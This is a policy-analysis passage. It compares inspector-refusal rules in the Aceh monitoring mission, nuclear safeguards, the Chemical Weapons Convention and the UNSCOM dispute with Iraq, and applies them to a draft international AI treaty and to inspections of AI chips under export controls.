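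The security commission met every week in Banda Aceh, the provincial capital. Irwandi Yusuf, who was elected governor a year later, represented GAM, and Major-General Bambang Darmono represented the government. District commissions dealt with local disputes before they could grow. All the commissions decided by consensus, but Feith could rule if the parties failed to agree, so neither side could block a finding as had happened in 2003. After a violent incident, the monitors heard both sides, did their own forensic investigation and issued a ruling. Neither side challenged any of these rulings, according to Schulze, but there were few of them, and the parties settled most of their differences in the commission.

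The meetings also let the mission correct the army without a public confrontation. In the first weeks, monitors heard that soldiers were patrolling aggressively, that army intelligence officers were questioning and photographing former fighters, and that mobile police were beating people and extorting money. Schulze writes that this stopped once the mission raised it with Darmono. Feith adds that the government more than once agreed to joint statements condemning the army's excesses.

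President Yudhoyono told his generals not to worry about the mission because it had no authority to rule on disputes between the government and GAM, according to a September 2005 newspaper report that Zulham cites. The memorandum did give the mission that authority. Yudhoyono's misleading assurance may have delayed opposition from the army before the mission made its first rulings.

### Counting weapons and soldiers

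GAM disarmed and the government withdrew forces in alternating stages. Between the 10th and the 20th of each month from September to December, GAM was to hand over a quarter of its 840 weapons. The government then had until about the end of the month to withdraw a quarter of the soldiers and police it had brought in from outside Aceh, so neither side had to give up more than a quarter before it saw what the other did.

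Two days before a handover, GAM told the mission which area it had chosen. It named the exact place only three hours ahead, which gave the monitors time to set up generators and power saws. After some shooting incidents, the mission designated roads for the weapons transports, and the army and police kept their roadblocks off them.

Four mobile teams under Kalle Liesinen, a retired Finnish colonel, registered and photographed the weapons GAM handed in. Representatives of the mission and the government examined each weapon and classed it as functional, disputed or rejected. A weapon counted only if it had a steel barrel and chamber and could fire lethal ammunition. The monitors cut the accepted weapons into three pieces in front of villagers and journalists. They gave GAM a receipt for the weapons and got one from the government for the scrap.

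| Stage (2005) | Weapons offered | Rejected | Accepted | Soldiers withdrawn | Police withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 279 | 36 | 243 | 6,671 | 1,300 |
| October | 291 | 58 | 233 | 6,097 | 1,050 |
| November | 286 | 64 | 222 | 5,596 | 1,350 |
| December | 162 | 20 | 142 | 7,628 | 2,150 |
| Official total | 1,018 | 178 | 840 | 25,890 | 5,791 |

The figures come from Beeck, who took them from the mission's website. The figures for each stage add up to 102 more soldiers and 59 more police than the official totals, and she does not explain why. The last police officers left on 5 January 2006, a few days after the deadline.

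The government disputed 52 of the 476 weapons that the monitors accepted in September and October. These were 40 mm grenade launchers, and the criteria described a standard firearm as "basically a factory-made type of weapon". The launchers met every other criterion and the mission had the final say, so it counted them. By the end of November the government was disputing 67 weapons. Beeck writes that Feith accepted three of these and disqualified 64, but her own table lists 698 weapons accepted by November and 142 in December. Those add up to exactly 840, so all 67 must have been counted.

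The disputes continued to the end. One day in mid-December, GAM offered 51 weapons at Blangkejeren, in Gayo Lues district. The mission rejected four and accepted 47, but the army was still questioning three of those it accepted, according to Kompas' *AMM's presence does not need to be extended past March* (2005).

The government kept withdrawing troops while it lost these arguments, perhaps because losing them did it little harm. The figure of 840 weapons was negotiated, and nobody outside GAM knew how many it had. Beeck cites estimates of 3,000 to 5,000 fighters, about one in three of them armed, which would mean 1,000 to 1,700 weapons. GAM's leaders stated in writing on 20 December that they had no weapons left under their command in Aceh. The mission could verify that GAM had handed over the agreed number, but not that it had disarmed completely. The army was satisfied anyway. Schulze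 explains that it measured victory by weapons captured and saw the handovers as the completion of its own work.

GAM caused the most serious crisis. In November it replaced its representative on the disarmament team, and the new representative announced that there were no weapons left, although the European monitors had seen more. After intense negotiations GAM produced these weapons, and the last stage of disarmament went ahead on schedule.

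Monitors checked the withdrawals by counting the departing soldiers at the ports. In January and February 2006 they visited the units that remained and concluded that the government had fully complied. GAM still worried about how many soldiers were left. Schulze attributes this worry to thirty years of war with the government, not to doubts about the monitors.

### Three extensions and a smaller mission

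Three months before the first mandate ended in March 2006, the army's commander in Aceh, Major General Supiadin, told reporters that there were no strong grounds to extend it, because both sides had kept their commitments. GAM's deputy spokesman, Munawar Riza, wanted the monitors to stay for at least 15 more months. He argued that the passage of the self-government law, the election campaign and the creation of new parties would be dangerous without monitors.

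Against its commander's advice, the government joined GAM in requesting all three extensions, each of three months. Beeck reports that the last extension followed a direct request from Yudhoyono, who wanted an international presence before the local elections of 11 December 2006. The EU kept the extensions short to stop the parties from slowing down.

The mission shrank to about 85 people in March 2006 and to 36 in September. It also became more European. By Schulze's figures, Southeast Asians made up 93 of 218 monitors (43 per cent) at the start and 7 of 36 (19 per cent) at the end. Neither Schulze nor Beeck mentions any Indonesian request for a different mix of nationalities when the mission was renewed.

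### Complaints about nationality

Schulze, Beeck, Feith and Aspinall record no complaint by either party about monitors from a particular country once the mission had started. The nearest thing to one came from a legislator before it began. In June 2005, an advance team of seven Europeans and three Southeast Asians visited Aceh during the peace talks. Djoko Susilo, a member of parliament's defence commission, complained to the Associated Press that "a monitoring team from the E.U." had arrived and was "internationalizing what is Indonesia's problem." He mentioned only the Europeans, but he objected to foreign involvement in general.

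Of all the mission's staff, its Indonesian employees may have had the most sensitive origins. The mission hired many of them from Java because they spoke better English. GAM had long regarded Javanese migrants in Aceh as colonial settlers, and Beeck thought the hiring could have caused tension, as well as depriving Acehnese of a part in the peace process. She does not report that GAM objected.

### Did the mix of nationalities secure acceptance?

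The mix of EU and Southeast Asian monitors helped the mission get into Aceh because it included the monitors each side wanted. According to research that Zulham cites, GAM insisted on the EU, and Indonesia may at first have wanted only its neighbours. Feith also credits the Southeast Asians with giving the mission "regional legitimacy".

It is less clear that the mix of nationalities kept the mission there. Thai and Filipino officers had served in the truce that collapsed in 2003, so having Southeast Asians present was not enough by itself. Their share of the later mission fell by more than half without any visible loss of acceptance, although the hardest work was done by then. Schulze does not include the mix among her five reasons for the mission's success, which are the parties' commitment, the impartiality of Feith and the mission, the support of individual EU states, the quick amnesty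 together with the weekly meetings, and restraint on human rights.

The mission's record suggests that acceptance depended more on whether a task's results could be counted than on the monitors' nationality. The same mix of monitors handled every task, but the parties trusted them more on some tasks than on others. Both sides praised the work on weapons, though GAM was less happy about the amnesty. The government had released 298 prisoners two days after the signing and another 1,424 at the end of August, but a few cases dragged on because the parties disagreed about whether the prisoners were rebels or criminals. GAM felt the mission pushed less firmly on these cases.

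The self-government law also divided the parties. Parliament passed it in July 2006, more than three months late. Hamid Awaluddin, the justice minister, told Schulze that the mission had kept the government to the timetable "without interfering in the substance". He meant this as praise, but some in GAM thought the mission should have fought over the substance. It is easier to agree on whether a weapon has a steel barrel than on whether a law gives a province enough autonomy. The comparison is imperfect because the mission dealt with weapons first, when it was at its largest and the parties had the most to lose.

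GAM seems to have trusted the mission to the end despite these complaints. For most of 2006 it refused to give the government the names of 3,000 fighters who were due assistance, because it feared the police would use the list to arrest them if the peace failed. Late that year it gave the list to the mission, which passed it on to the government's reintegration agency. Beeck reports this handover in her longer study, but in her January 2007 paper she writes that GAM was still refusing. The parties kept the handover so quiet that most of the people she interviewed had not heard of it, which may explain the contradiction.

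The tsunami of December 2004 may have made it easier for Aceh, a province long closed to outsiders, to accept foreigners, but it does not explain why the government and GAM still wanted these particular monitors in late 2006. The UK government's *Indonesia case study* says the relief effort created an atmosphere "conducive to peace", and Feith recalls that survivors put enormous pressure on both sides to settle. But the two sides had been in secret contact since the summer of 2003, and the same tsunami struck Sri Lanka, where the truce still collapsed.

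The parties' resolve to settle explains more. There is evidence of it from before the mission arrived, so we don't have to rely on the circular argument that they must have been resolved because the peace held. Yudhoyono had campaigned on ending the conflict, and GAM's guerrillas were starving in parts of the jungle. Resolve also helps explain why GAM found more weapons in November, and why the government went on withdrawing troops when the mission overruled it. The Tamil Tigers, by contrast, held territory and had a much stronger army, so Schulze concluded that the Aceh model would not work in Sri Lanka at the time.

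### Restraint on human rights

The memorandum gave the mission the task of monitoring human rights in Aceh, but EU governments wrote a mandate that limited this to matters connected with disarmament, troop withdrawals and the reintegration of fighters. Amnesty International's *A briefing for EU and ASEAN countries* (2005) had asked for public reports at least once a month and warned against "silent witnesses". According to Aspinall, the mission had only about three human rights specialists at its headquarters. It recruited nine more people as human rights monitors but chose not to post anyone with that designation to the districts, partly because they might have become targets.

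One prominent Acehnese activist told Aspinall that the mission had "completely failed on human rights". Critics say it did not properly investigate a man's death during a clash at Paya Bakong in North Aceh, a charge most of its senior staff reject. It also did not intervene when villagers dug up mass graves and presumably destroyed evidence, because it took its mandate to cover only abuses after the signing. A former member blamed the number of ex-soldiers among the monitors, who the member said tended to "side with the state". This complaint was about the monitors' profession and could have applied to Europeans and Asians alike.

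A senior official told Schulze that if the mission had announced a focus on human rights in 2005, "we would have been finished." Aspinall agrees that pushing hard on human rights early could have provoked a backlash from the army, which had helped wreck the previous truce. But he thinks the mission was consistently too cautious, even if bolder steps would have changed little. He also rejects Schulze's suggestion that future missions in similar places might need a more limited human rights mandate. Aspinall's view fits the evidence better, because the government had already agreed to joint statements condemning the army, and the mission had survived them.

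The mix of nationalities may have contributed to this caution. In Accord's *A sensitive mission* (2008), Schulze writes that the presence of the ASEAN states "undoubtedly also played a role" in the mission's passive approach, along with the EU's failure to give it guidance or political backing. She gives no example. If she is right, the Southeast Asian monitors made the mission more acceptable partly by making it more cautious, so the mix of nationalities and the caution are not really competing explanations for the parties' acceptance.

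The memorandum had also provided for a human rights court and a truth commission, but neither existed when the mission left in December 2006. GAM had not pressed for them, perhaps because some of its own members had reason to fear them. The mission's restraint harmed mainly the victims of past abuses, whose consent the mission did not need in order to stay.

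## Three positions on refusing inspectors by nationality

Under the main nuclear and chemical inspection regimes, an inspectorate proposes named inspectors and a state accepts or refuses each one, a procedure called designation. The Ceasefire Agreement in Sri Lanka and the Helsinki memorandum did not set out how a party could object to an ordinary monitor. Drafters of such rules have at least three options. They can let a state refuse anyone at any time. They can let it refuse people in advance, but not once the inspectorate has announced an inspection. Or they can treat the exclusion of one nationality as a refusal of the whole inspectorate.

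A treaty on AI would have to choose among these positions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty, which proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, to the most dangerous AI development. Its clause on inspecting suspected sites puts fewer limits on refusing inspectors than the nuclear or chemical rules do.

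### Letting a state refuse anyone

A state that admits foreigners to its most sensitive buildings cannot make them forget what they see. If an inspector works for another country's intelligence service, the host will probably find out too late. The host also cannot always explain its suspicions, because doing so may reveal how it got them. So there is a good case for letting it refuse an inspector without giving reasons. The inspectorate loses little if it can send somebody equally good, and states may join a treaty they would otherwise reject.

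Nuclear safeguards work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have promised not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Its agreements with these states follow a model, INFCIRC/153, which it drew up to implement the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under paragraph 85, the agency's director general sends the state the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each proposed inspector, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. The director general can designate only people the state has accepted, so a failure to reply does not count as acceptance. If the two sides cannot complete this procedure in time for the first inspections under a new agreement, the agency designates inspectors temporarily.

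Acceptance is also easy to withdraw. Under paragraph 9, a state may object when the agency proposes an inspector "or at any other time after a designation has been made", and the agency must then propose someone else. The agency normally names the inspectors when it gives notice of a routine inspection, at least 24 hours ahead for the facilities of most concern and a week ahead for others. Neither paragraph prevents a state from objecting to an inspector named in the notice.

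The main limit on refusals is political. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors "with a view to appropriate action", which the model agreement does not define. Under a separate clause, the board can formally report a state if the agency cannot verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material. A state would therefore run a serious risk if it refused every inspector, though perhaps not if it refused only the best ones.

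Iran came close to refusing inspectors by nationality in September 2023, when it withdrew its acceptance of several International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors, shortly after removing another. They were experts in uranium enrichment, which can produce material for a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors there. He called the step "disproportionate and unprecedented" but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

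Iran's foreign ministry said that Iran was retaliating for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). The explanation reported there did not mention secrecy. Three days after Grossi's statement, the four governments replied in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023) that Iran's actions would undermine the IAEA's ability to do its job.

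Grossi described the inspectors by their expertise and did not give their nationalities, so it is not clear that Iran objected to their nationality. But like the Tamil Tigers in 2006, Iran removed people because of what governments had done, without accusing the people themselves of misconduct. Iran could do this under a clause in its agreement, whereas the Tigers had to go back on their promise to protect the monitors.

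The case also shows that an inspectorate cannot always easily replace an inspector whom a state refuses. Someone who counts sealed containers is much easier to replace than someone who knows what a particular enrichment plant looked like five years ago.

Iran evidently kept the exclusions in place despite the protests, because in November 2023 Grossi was still calling them a "very serious blow" to the agency's work, VOA reported. Scher and colleagues recount that Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. After that, any dispute about access in Iran involved much more than the choice of inspectors.

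### Letting a state refuse early but not late

A state can vet inspectors before it knows which building they will visit. If it objects only when they are on their way, it may be trying to gain time or to keep out the one person who would recognise what it is hiding. This is a reason to allow early objections and forbid late ones, even if nobody can tell an honest objection from a dishonest one.

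The states that wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, adopted this rule. Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the procedure:

1. Within 30 days of the convention's entry into force, its Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors, sends every member state their names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications.
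2. Each state immediately acknowledges the list and then has 30 days to refuse anyone on it in writing. It may give a reason but does not have to. If it does not refuse an inspector in time, that inspector counts as designated.
3. An inspector whom a state has refused may not take part in inspections on its territory. The secretariat proposes more people if it needs them.
4. A state may object to a designated inspector later, but the objection takes effect only 30 days after the secretariat receives it.
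5. Once the secretariat has notified a state of an inspection, the state may not seek to remove anyone named in the team.

Suppose a state objects to an inspector on 1 March. The objection takes effect on 31 March. If the secretariat announces an inspection on 20 March and names that inspector, the state has to admit them. It also has to issue multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors, so it cannot accept inspectors and then delay their visas.

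None of this forbids refusing inspectors by nationality. A state could strike every American off the list in the first 30 days without explaining itself. The only limit is that it must accept enough inspectors for the secretariat to rotate them. If refusals leave too few, or otherwise hamper the secretariat's work, its director-general must refer the problem to the convention's Executive Council, a committee of member states. The annex does not specify what the council should then do.

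The Tigers at first gave Norway one month to remove the 37 monitors, about as long as an objection to an already accepted inspector takes to come into effect under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Norway could not meet that deadline because it had no list of replacements whom both parties had already accepted. The chemical inspectorate keeps such a list, which probably matters more than the exact number of days.

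The Chemical Weapons Convention has further rules for challenge inspections, which a member state can request when it suspects another of cheating. Under Part X of the convention's annex, only inspectors the secretariat has specially designated for this work may take part, and no national of the accusing or accused state may join the team. If the United States accused China, no inspector could be American or Chinese. This is selection by nationality, like Indonesia's choice of which neighbours to invite to Aceh, but it applies equally to both sides. The accusing state may send an observer if the accused state agrees, which it should normally do, and the final report must record any refusal.

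The accused state can also protect its secrets through managed access, which limits what inspectors see. It may cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers, or have the inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random to inspect. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. Managed access weakens the argument for an unrestricted right to refuse inspectors, because it protects the state against every inspector, including spies it has failed to identify.

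No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, so the rule against late objections had not been tested in one. Nobody knows whether an accused state with something to hide would honour the rule once inspectors had arrived. It could still turn an inspector back, but it would be breaking a specific promise, and other governments could say so. In 2023, by contrast, Grossi had to condemn Iran for something he admitted it was allowed to do.

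### Treating one excluded nationality as a refusal of everyone

Both sets of rules let a state shape the inspectorate, within limits. The opposing position is that the inspectors are a single body, so a state must accept all of them or none. Otherwise it can exclude the nationality whose inspectors know the most or press the hardest and still claim to be cooperating. It loses that advantage if excluding Americans has the same consequences as excluding everyone. The Aceh memorandum was closer to this position because it denied both parties a veto over the mission's actions.

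Iraq provides the main precedent. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. By October 1997 the commission had concluded that Iraq was still hiding important information, and the Council had threatened to ban Iraqi officials from travelling. On 29 October Iraq ordered all American inspection team members to leave within a week, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Collapse of Iraq-UNSCOM Relations*.

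The UN (1997) recorded that a UN aircraft from Bahrain landed near Baghdad the next day and that Iraqi officials refused entry to three Americans on board. On 2 November they turned away two American members of the commission. On each of the next five days Iraq kept inspectors out of sites because of their nationality. The commission evidently kept sending teams that included Americans, although it could have avoided the confrontation by leaving them behind.

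On 12 November the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1137. According to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the Council demanded that Iraq rescind its order, imposed the travel ban and declared its "firm intention to take further measures" if necessary. It condemned the order as an attempt to impose conditions on cooperation with the commission. The Council so treated the dispute as one about the whole inspectorate, and did not ask whether Iraq had grounds to distrust Americans.

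Iraq responded on 13 November by telling the Americans to leave immediately. The commission's executive chairman then withdrew most of the other staff too, leaving a few people in Baghdad to look after the premises and equipment, according to a UN chronology. Diplomacy, mostly by Russia, defused the immediate crisis, and the inspectors went back, including the Americans. The Nordic governments responded differently in 2006, when three withdrew their monitors and two kept theirs in place.

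The policy worked, at least in that Iraq did not get an inspectorate without Americans. But a treaty could not easily reproduce the conditions under which it worked. The Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country and could punish Iraqi officials without Iraq's agreement. By mid-November the United States and some of its allies also appeared to be preparing strong countermeasures, possibly including military action. It is hard to say how much the commission's withdrawal added to this pressure. The success also did not last, since Scher and colleagues note that Iraq's continued failure to comply eventually led to a bombing campaign in 1998.

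The threat to withdraw all inspectors works only on a state that wants the inspections to continue, perhaps because it wants sanctions lifted or its rival inspected in return. A state that wants no inspectors could exclude one nationality and wait for the others to leave. The joint threat available to the Nordic governments in 2006 had the same limitation.

This rule is also unfair to a state with good evidence that one government uses its inspectors as spies, because the state could not act on that evidence without losing the whole inspectorate. A treaty could address this by letting states object to named individuals but not to whole nationalities. But a state could get round that limit by refusing people of one nationality one by one, as Indonesia might have done in Aceh, unless somebody examined its reasons or at least watched for a pattern.

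### What the draft AI agreement permits

Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Under their draft, an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate verification. States would have to keep all but small groups of AI chips in declared buildings that inspectors could enter.

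Article X covers challenge inspections of suspected sites. The Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. The country concerned must then grant access within 24 hours, and no country has to admit more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the limit. Under paragraph 3(d), "both the Party being inspected and the Party that requested the inspection" must approve the inspectors. The Technical Body works with the parties to keep lists of approved people.

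The table compares this with the older rules.

| | Nuclear model agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI agreement, challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a proposal | 30 days | 30 days | No limit stated |
| If the state does not answer | No designation | Designation | Not stated |
| Later objections | At any time | Effective after 30 days, and barred for an announced inspection | Not stated |
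| How many inspectors a state must accept | No number, but the board can consider repeated refusals | Enough for rotation | Not stated |
| Nationals of the accusing state | No special rule | Excluded | Allowed if both parties approve |

Suppose France has joined the agreement without a seat on the Executive Council, and the council approves an American request to inspect a warehouse near Lyon. France has to open the warehouse within 24 hours. But it could refuse every American inspector, or every inspector from a state with an advanced AI industry, and Article X would not require it to give a reason. If France approved nobody, it would still have to grant access, but no team would be entitled to enter. The United States could complain under the dispute procedure, which gives France 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. The council could eventually call for sanctions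 or make France give up hardware, but by then France would have had several days to move chips.

The draft offers some protection during the 24 hours by letting officials from another party inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. France's right of approval does not seem to cover these officials, so an American whom France had kept off the team might still search vehicles as they leave.

The approval clause matters less to the United States and China. Each has a seat on the council, which acts by consensus, so each can block a challenge inspection of its own territory. The clause also lets them obstruct one less openly. China, for example, could vote for an inspection to appear cooperative, then approve only inspectors it expected to be lenient. The United States could refuse those inspectors in turn, and the two could deadlock over the team after agreeing on the inspection.

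On a more generous reading, the draft would work much like the chemical rules if the Technical Body settled the lists before anyone made an accusation and the parties could not later strike people off. Scher and colleagues may intend this, since they write that they modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the article lacks the safeguards against late refusals. In their notes on it, they do not discuss inspectors' nationality, so they should not be credited with the view that states should be free to exclude a nationality. Adding deadlines, a rule that silence means acceptance, a minimum number of inspectors and a ban on objections after an inspection has been called would close most of the gap with the chemical rules.

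Elsewhere, the draft requires inspectors to represent particular states. Under Article IV, nobody may start a medium-sized training run, the computation that produces an AI model, until inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC" have approved it in writing at the site. (The largest runs are banned altogether.) Under Article IX, the two countries could also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

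A country that refused to admit the Chinese inspector could not lawfully begin its training run. This consequence would be immediate, and nobody would have to prove bad faith. Article VII could have a similar effect on chips already in use. If the Technical Body cannot get enough assurance that chips are not being used for prohibited work, the owner must switch them off. Scher and colleagues do not apply this rule to a state that has refused inspectors, but the wording seems to cover that case. The United States and China could again protect themselves, because each can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

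Article VII also allows "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" at sensitive sites, which would give a host less to fear from inspectors of any nationality. But under Article X, the Technical Body passes all its inspection results unfiltered to Washington and Beijing, so the American government would still receive the findings of a team with no Americans on it. Excluding Americans would only stop them from noticing things the team left out of its report.

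### Other proposals from 2024 to 2026

Other writers on AI verification discuss inspections mainly as a technical and organisational problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that "international inspectors" could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. They ask in particular how the American and Chinese governments would check on each other. In their summary of the method, they do not say whether the inspectors in each country would be nationals of the other, nationals of third countries or staff of an international agency.

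*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and how the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model inspection agreement. It proposes trial inspections of only the largest clusters of chips, perhaps by examining randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. This would limit what inspectors could learn. The discussion of these inspections does not cover who the inspectors would be or who could refuse them.

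The passages on inspections in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cover what inspectors would look for, such as undeclared clusters and hidden rooms in new buildings, but do not mention nationality. Neither does the assessment of physical inspection in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates the method as ready to use now but limited by labour, because inspections take many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. If that is right, nationality objections could weaken verification even when a treaty permits them, since every refusal would shrink a workforce that was already too small.

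## How far the two cases apply to AI inspections

An AI treaty would differ from both ceasefires in who the parties are, how they could keep inspectors out and what they would fear from inspectors.

The Tigers and GAM were armed movements facing a state, whereas the main parties to an AI treaty would be the United States and China. Nobody could pressure these two as Ahtisaari pressured GAM, and they would supply many of the inspectors themselves. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve each medium-sized training run. Nobody would expect the Chinese inspector at a data centre in Virginia to be neutral, so the Tigers' second premise, that a monitor carries the stance of the state that sends them, would be true by design. This would do little harm, because the other side would have its own inspector there. Washington and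 Moscow verified the START I nuclear treaty this way, carrying out hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The ceasefire cases therefore apply mainly to inspectors from third states, whom the two powers would need if they wanted somebody else to settle their disagreements.

The closest parallel to paired inspectors is the committee in Aceh in 2002 and 2003, on which each side blocked findings against itself, so violations went unpunished. Under the draft treaty, a deadlock between the American and Chinese inspectors would instead stop the training run, which is a safer outcome.

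The Tigers removed monitors by ceasing to protect them, and Finland withdrew its citizens because they might be killed. China or the United States would instead refuse inspectors visas, which wouldn't endanger them, so the sending governments should find it easier to hold firm. But a host could also refuse people less openly, by leaving their visa applications unanswered.

Finally, the Tigers said they feared biased rulings, whereas a state that opens its data centres has to fear espionage. An inspector could learn how a company trains its models or what the military uses its chips for. An inspector's good conduct is less reassuring here, because a spy could also carry out inspections fairly.

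### Counting chips and judging complaints

Whether a government's policy casts doubt on its nationals' impartiality may depend on the work they do. A chip count should come out the same whoever does it, which is a reason to think inspectors' nationality hardly matters. But inspectors often have to decide what to include in the count, so their nationality could still affect the result.

Both ceasefires give the first view some support. The Tigers objected to monitors from EU states judging them, but not to talking to those monitors, and in Aceh the parties trusted the mission more on weapons than on amnesty cases. But the weapons count also involved judgement, as shown by the dispute over the grenade launchers, which the government lost.

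Some AI inspections would be close to pure counting. Under the draft agreement, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared building. An inspector of any nationality who finds 200 H100s in an undeclared warehouse has found a violation. Scher and Thiergart favour another check that is nearly as simple. Inspectors could check the cables to confirm that a data centre's chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to answer users' questions with an existing model, but not for the chips to join a large training run spread over several sites.

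Other tasks would give inspectors more discretion than the monitors in Sri Lanka had. The American and Chinese inspectors would check that a company's training code used only approved techniques, and inspectors from either country could withhold approval or demand changes. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that anyone could reliably tell what chips are doing from external signs such as power consumption, at least if a government were trying to hide it.

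The comparison with Aceh fails because AI inspections can expose secrets. Measuring a rifle barrel revealed nothing that GAM needed to hide, but the more exact measurements of AI chips tend to need closer access. One proposal is to rerun a sample of a company's declared computations and compare the results, which requires handling the company's code and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, but concede that this is "a tall order". Under the draft, inspectors may not take data or storage devices away from a training site, but they can still remember what they saw. A host might therefore accept a Dutch inspector's opinion more readily than a Dutch inspector's measurements, the reverse of what happened in Aceh.

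A trial could help settle whether inspectors' nationality affects their findings. Teams of different nationalities could inspect the same data centres separately, with a few discrepancies planted for them to find. If their counts agreed but their judgements differed in line with their governments' policies, a treaty could let inspectors of any nationality do the counting and leave the judgements to panels of mixed nationality. The trial would reveal less about espionage, unless someone also recorded which rooms the hosts kept each team out of.

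### Chip export controls as a test

The EU's listing made 37 monitors unacceptable to the Tigers, although the monitors' conduct had not changed. Under an AI treaty, a third state that restricted sales of chips or chipmaking machines to China could make its inspectors unacceptable to China in the same way. Like the listing, such restrictions are public and penalise only one party. Some states that could supply inspectors have already imposed them, following US controls introduced in October 2022, so it is possible to see how China has reacted.

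| States | Position on chip controls |
|---|---|
| Japan | Has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 |
| Netherlands | Has required licences for advanced chipmaking equipment since September 2023, and announced further controls in September 2024, October 2024 and January 2025 |
| South Korea | Had not matched the US controls by March 2025, but a US rule restricts its sales of some memory chips and equipment anyway |
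| Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil | Since November 2026, companies there have needed US licences to receive advanced chips |

The first three rows come from a survey of allied controls by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (CSIS 2025). The last row comes from Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

If China had applied a rule like the Tigers' to chip controls, it could have refused Japanese inspectors from July 2023 and Dutch ones from that September. The Dutch could have objected that their controls did not single out China. Their minister said in 2023 that Dutch export policy was "country-neutral", meaning that officials judge each application on its merits. The EU made no such claim about the Tigers, whom it listed by name.

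So far China has mostly answered chip controls with economic measures and protests. Its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that "China won't just swallow this". After the Dutch government took back control of the chip company Nexperia in 2025, partly under American pressure, China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortages shut Honda plants in Mexico, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. When Washington announced the licence rule for the five countries in the table's last row, the Chinese foreign ministry criticised the United States but not the five countries. Three years of controls had not made Dutch officials unwelcome in Beijing either. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, was there on 25 November 2026 and spoke against unilateral measures that reach into other countries (People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm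 jurisdiction* (2026)).

This is only weak evidence that China would accept Dutch inspectors, because admitting a minister is different from admitting an inspector to a data centre. Still, there are two reasons to expect chip controls to do less damage than the listing did. First, the listing denied the Tigers the equal status they wanted, whereas chip controls do not cast doubt on China's standing as a state. Second, the EU listed the Tigers on behalf of all its members, but it has no power to impose uniform export controls, so a Dutch restriction compromises only the Dutch.

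Espionage could still make chip export controls a reason to refuse inspectors. An inspector who records chips' serial numbers in a Chinese data centre may learn which ones reached China illegally, and by what route. A state that enforces the controls could use this information, so China would have grounds to refuse that state's nationals even if it trusted them to report honestly. A treaty could forbid using inspection data to enforce export controls, but it would be hard to prove that a government had complied.

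The Netherlands' position may soon change because the US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. It mainly concerns ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026 (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*), and Congress may pass it in December as part of the annual defence bill (Reuters, *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China*, 2026). Under the draft text, American officials would seek "countrywide controls" from allies, or others with the same practical effect (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026). If allies do not adopt comparable rules within 150 days, the US Commerce Department would have to extend American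 controls to their equipment (Xinhua, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026). The bill allows a national security waiver if talks need more time, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of its sponsors.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "extremely unwise" and announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden back the Dutch. Xinhua, as Chinese state media, has an interest in publicising the quarrel, but Reuters also reports Dutch and European opposition.

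If the bill became law, China's response could show why it objected to Dutch inspectors. The Dutch might adopt countrywide controls, and China could then say, as the Tigers did, that the inspectors' state had taken a side. If the Dutch refused, Washington would impose its own rules on Dutch machines. A Chinese government worried about Dutch neutrality should treat these two outcomes differently. If it refused Dutch inspectors in both cases, it would be objecting to the loss of the machines, or bargaining.

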